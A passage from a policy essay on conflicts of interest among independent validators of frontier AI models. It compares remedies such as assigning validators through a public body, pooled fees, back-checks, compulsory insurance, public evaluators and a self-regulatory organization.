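In a third version, an insurer covers each developer for up to $500 million and chooses the validator. Before A's report, the insurer put the chance of a maximum claim from Developer 1 at 1 percent a year, an expected cost of $5 million. The flaw raises the chance to 2 percent and the expected cost to $10 million. The insurer can charge Developer 1 more or insist on a repair, so A's honest report is worth much more to the insurer than the $1 million fee. A keeps the work, and its reputation with the insurer improves.

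The insurer has no financial stake in damage above its policy limit. If the flaw could cause $100 billion in damage, the insurer would bear only 0.5 percent of that. If developers choose their insurers, they could also shop for a lenient one. A rival insurer that relied on C might charge Developer 1 $5 million less. The rival would lose that $5 million on average, but its first claim might not come for decades.

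### What supports each remedy

Most of the remedies rest on evidence from other industries. Only public evaluators have much of a record in AI.

| Remedy | Support | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment by a public body | Part of the Gujarat package; no trial in AI | Weakens validators' incentive to win clients with better methods |
| Pooled fees | Part of the Gujarat package; no trial in AI | Do little if developers still choose the validator |
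| Back-checks | Part of the Gujarat package; the AI model assumes that government can find missed failures | Need a second competent team with the same access |
| Compulsory insurance | Theory, and experience with other risks | Cover is limited, and rare disasters are hard to price |
| Public evaluator | British and American institutes already test AI models | Needs scarce staff and, without a law, the developer's consent |
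| Self-regulatory organization | Precedents in securities and electricity | The industry may come to control it |

Scholl objects that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. A public body could preserve some of that competition by giving more audits to validators whose findings others can replicate. Validators would then compete to satisfy the public body instead of the developers.

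Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pool money to pay evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. The sums are small by the industry's standards. A developer at the FRONTIER Act's upper threshold spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI development. A levy of 0.1 percent on four such developers would raise $13.3 million, enough for about 13 audits at $1 million each. But if the pool paid whichever validator each developer chose, Validator A would still have lost the fee when it lost the client.

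Back-checks would make leniency easier to detect. In the example, repeating one audit in four would add $1 million to a total bill of $4 million. A licensing body could also give validators a model with a planted flaw and see who finds it. This would test validators without waiting for a real failure, but they might guess which model was the test, and a dangerous flaw could do harm if the model leaked.

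More than 200 researchers and evaluators have called on developers to give several groups the same access their own safety staff have. This would make the groups' verdicts easier to compare, but as with credit ratings, developers could mislead the public by publishing only the best one.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) prefers compulsory insurance to IVOs because insurers would put their own capital behind their judgments. It gives the example of fireproofing, which protects neighbouring houses as well as the owner's, so an insurer that covers the whole street gains more from it than any one owner does. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that such regulation has potential in frontier AI, but only with the right legal mandate. For example, developers should not be able to meet the requirement through an insurance company they own. The author's contact address is at an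 AI insurer, which did not fund the research.

Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. It took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify clients' precautions, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Insurers also cannot see which AI models their clients use or whether the promised controls exist. Insurers would need competent validators before they could price the risk, so insurance might change who hires validators without removing the need for them.

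A public evaluator would not depend on fees from developers. Britain's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, according to Brundage and colleagues. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works through voluntary agreements, and that most people able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants government review of the most advanced models to be compulsory, according to Amuse on X. That would give evaluators access to the models, but it would not solve the shortage of staff.

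Brundage and colleagues propose a self-regulatory organization modeled on bodies such as FINRA, which oversees American securities brokers, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects financial auditors. It would be private, so that it could pay competitive salaries, but government would approve its standards. They want many of its board members to come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. The organization could suspend a lenient validator, but if developers still chose their own validators, they could look for the most lenient of those that remained.

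The remedies work better together. If a public body chose the validator, its fee came from a pool, and the law guaranteed its access, Validator A could report the flaw without losing income. A lazy validator would keep its income too, so the public body would still need to back-check validators' work and have enough competent validators to replace any that failed.
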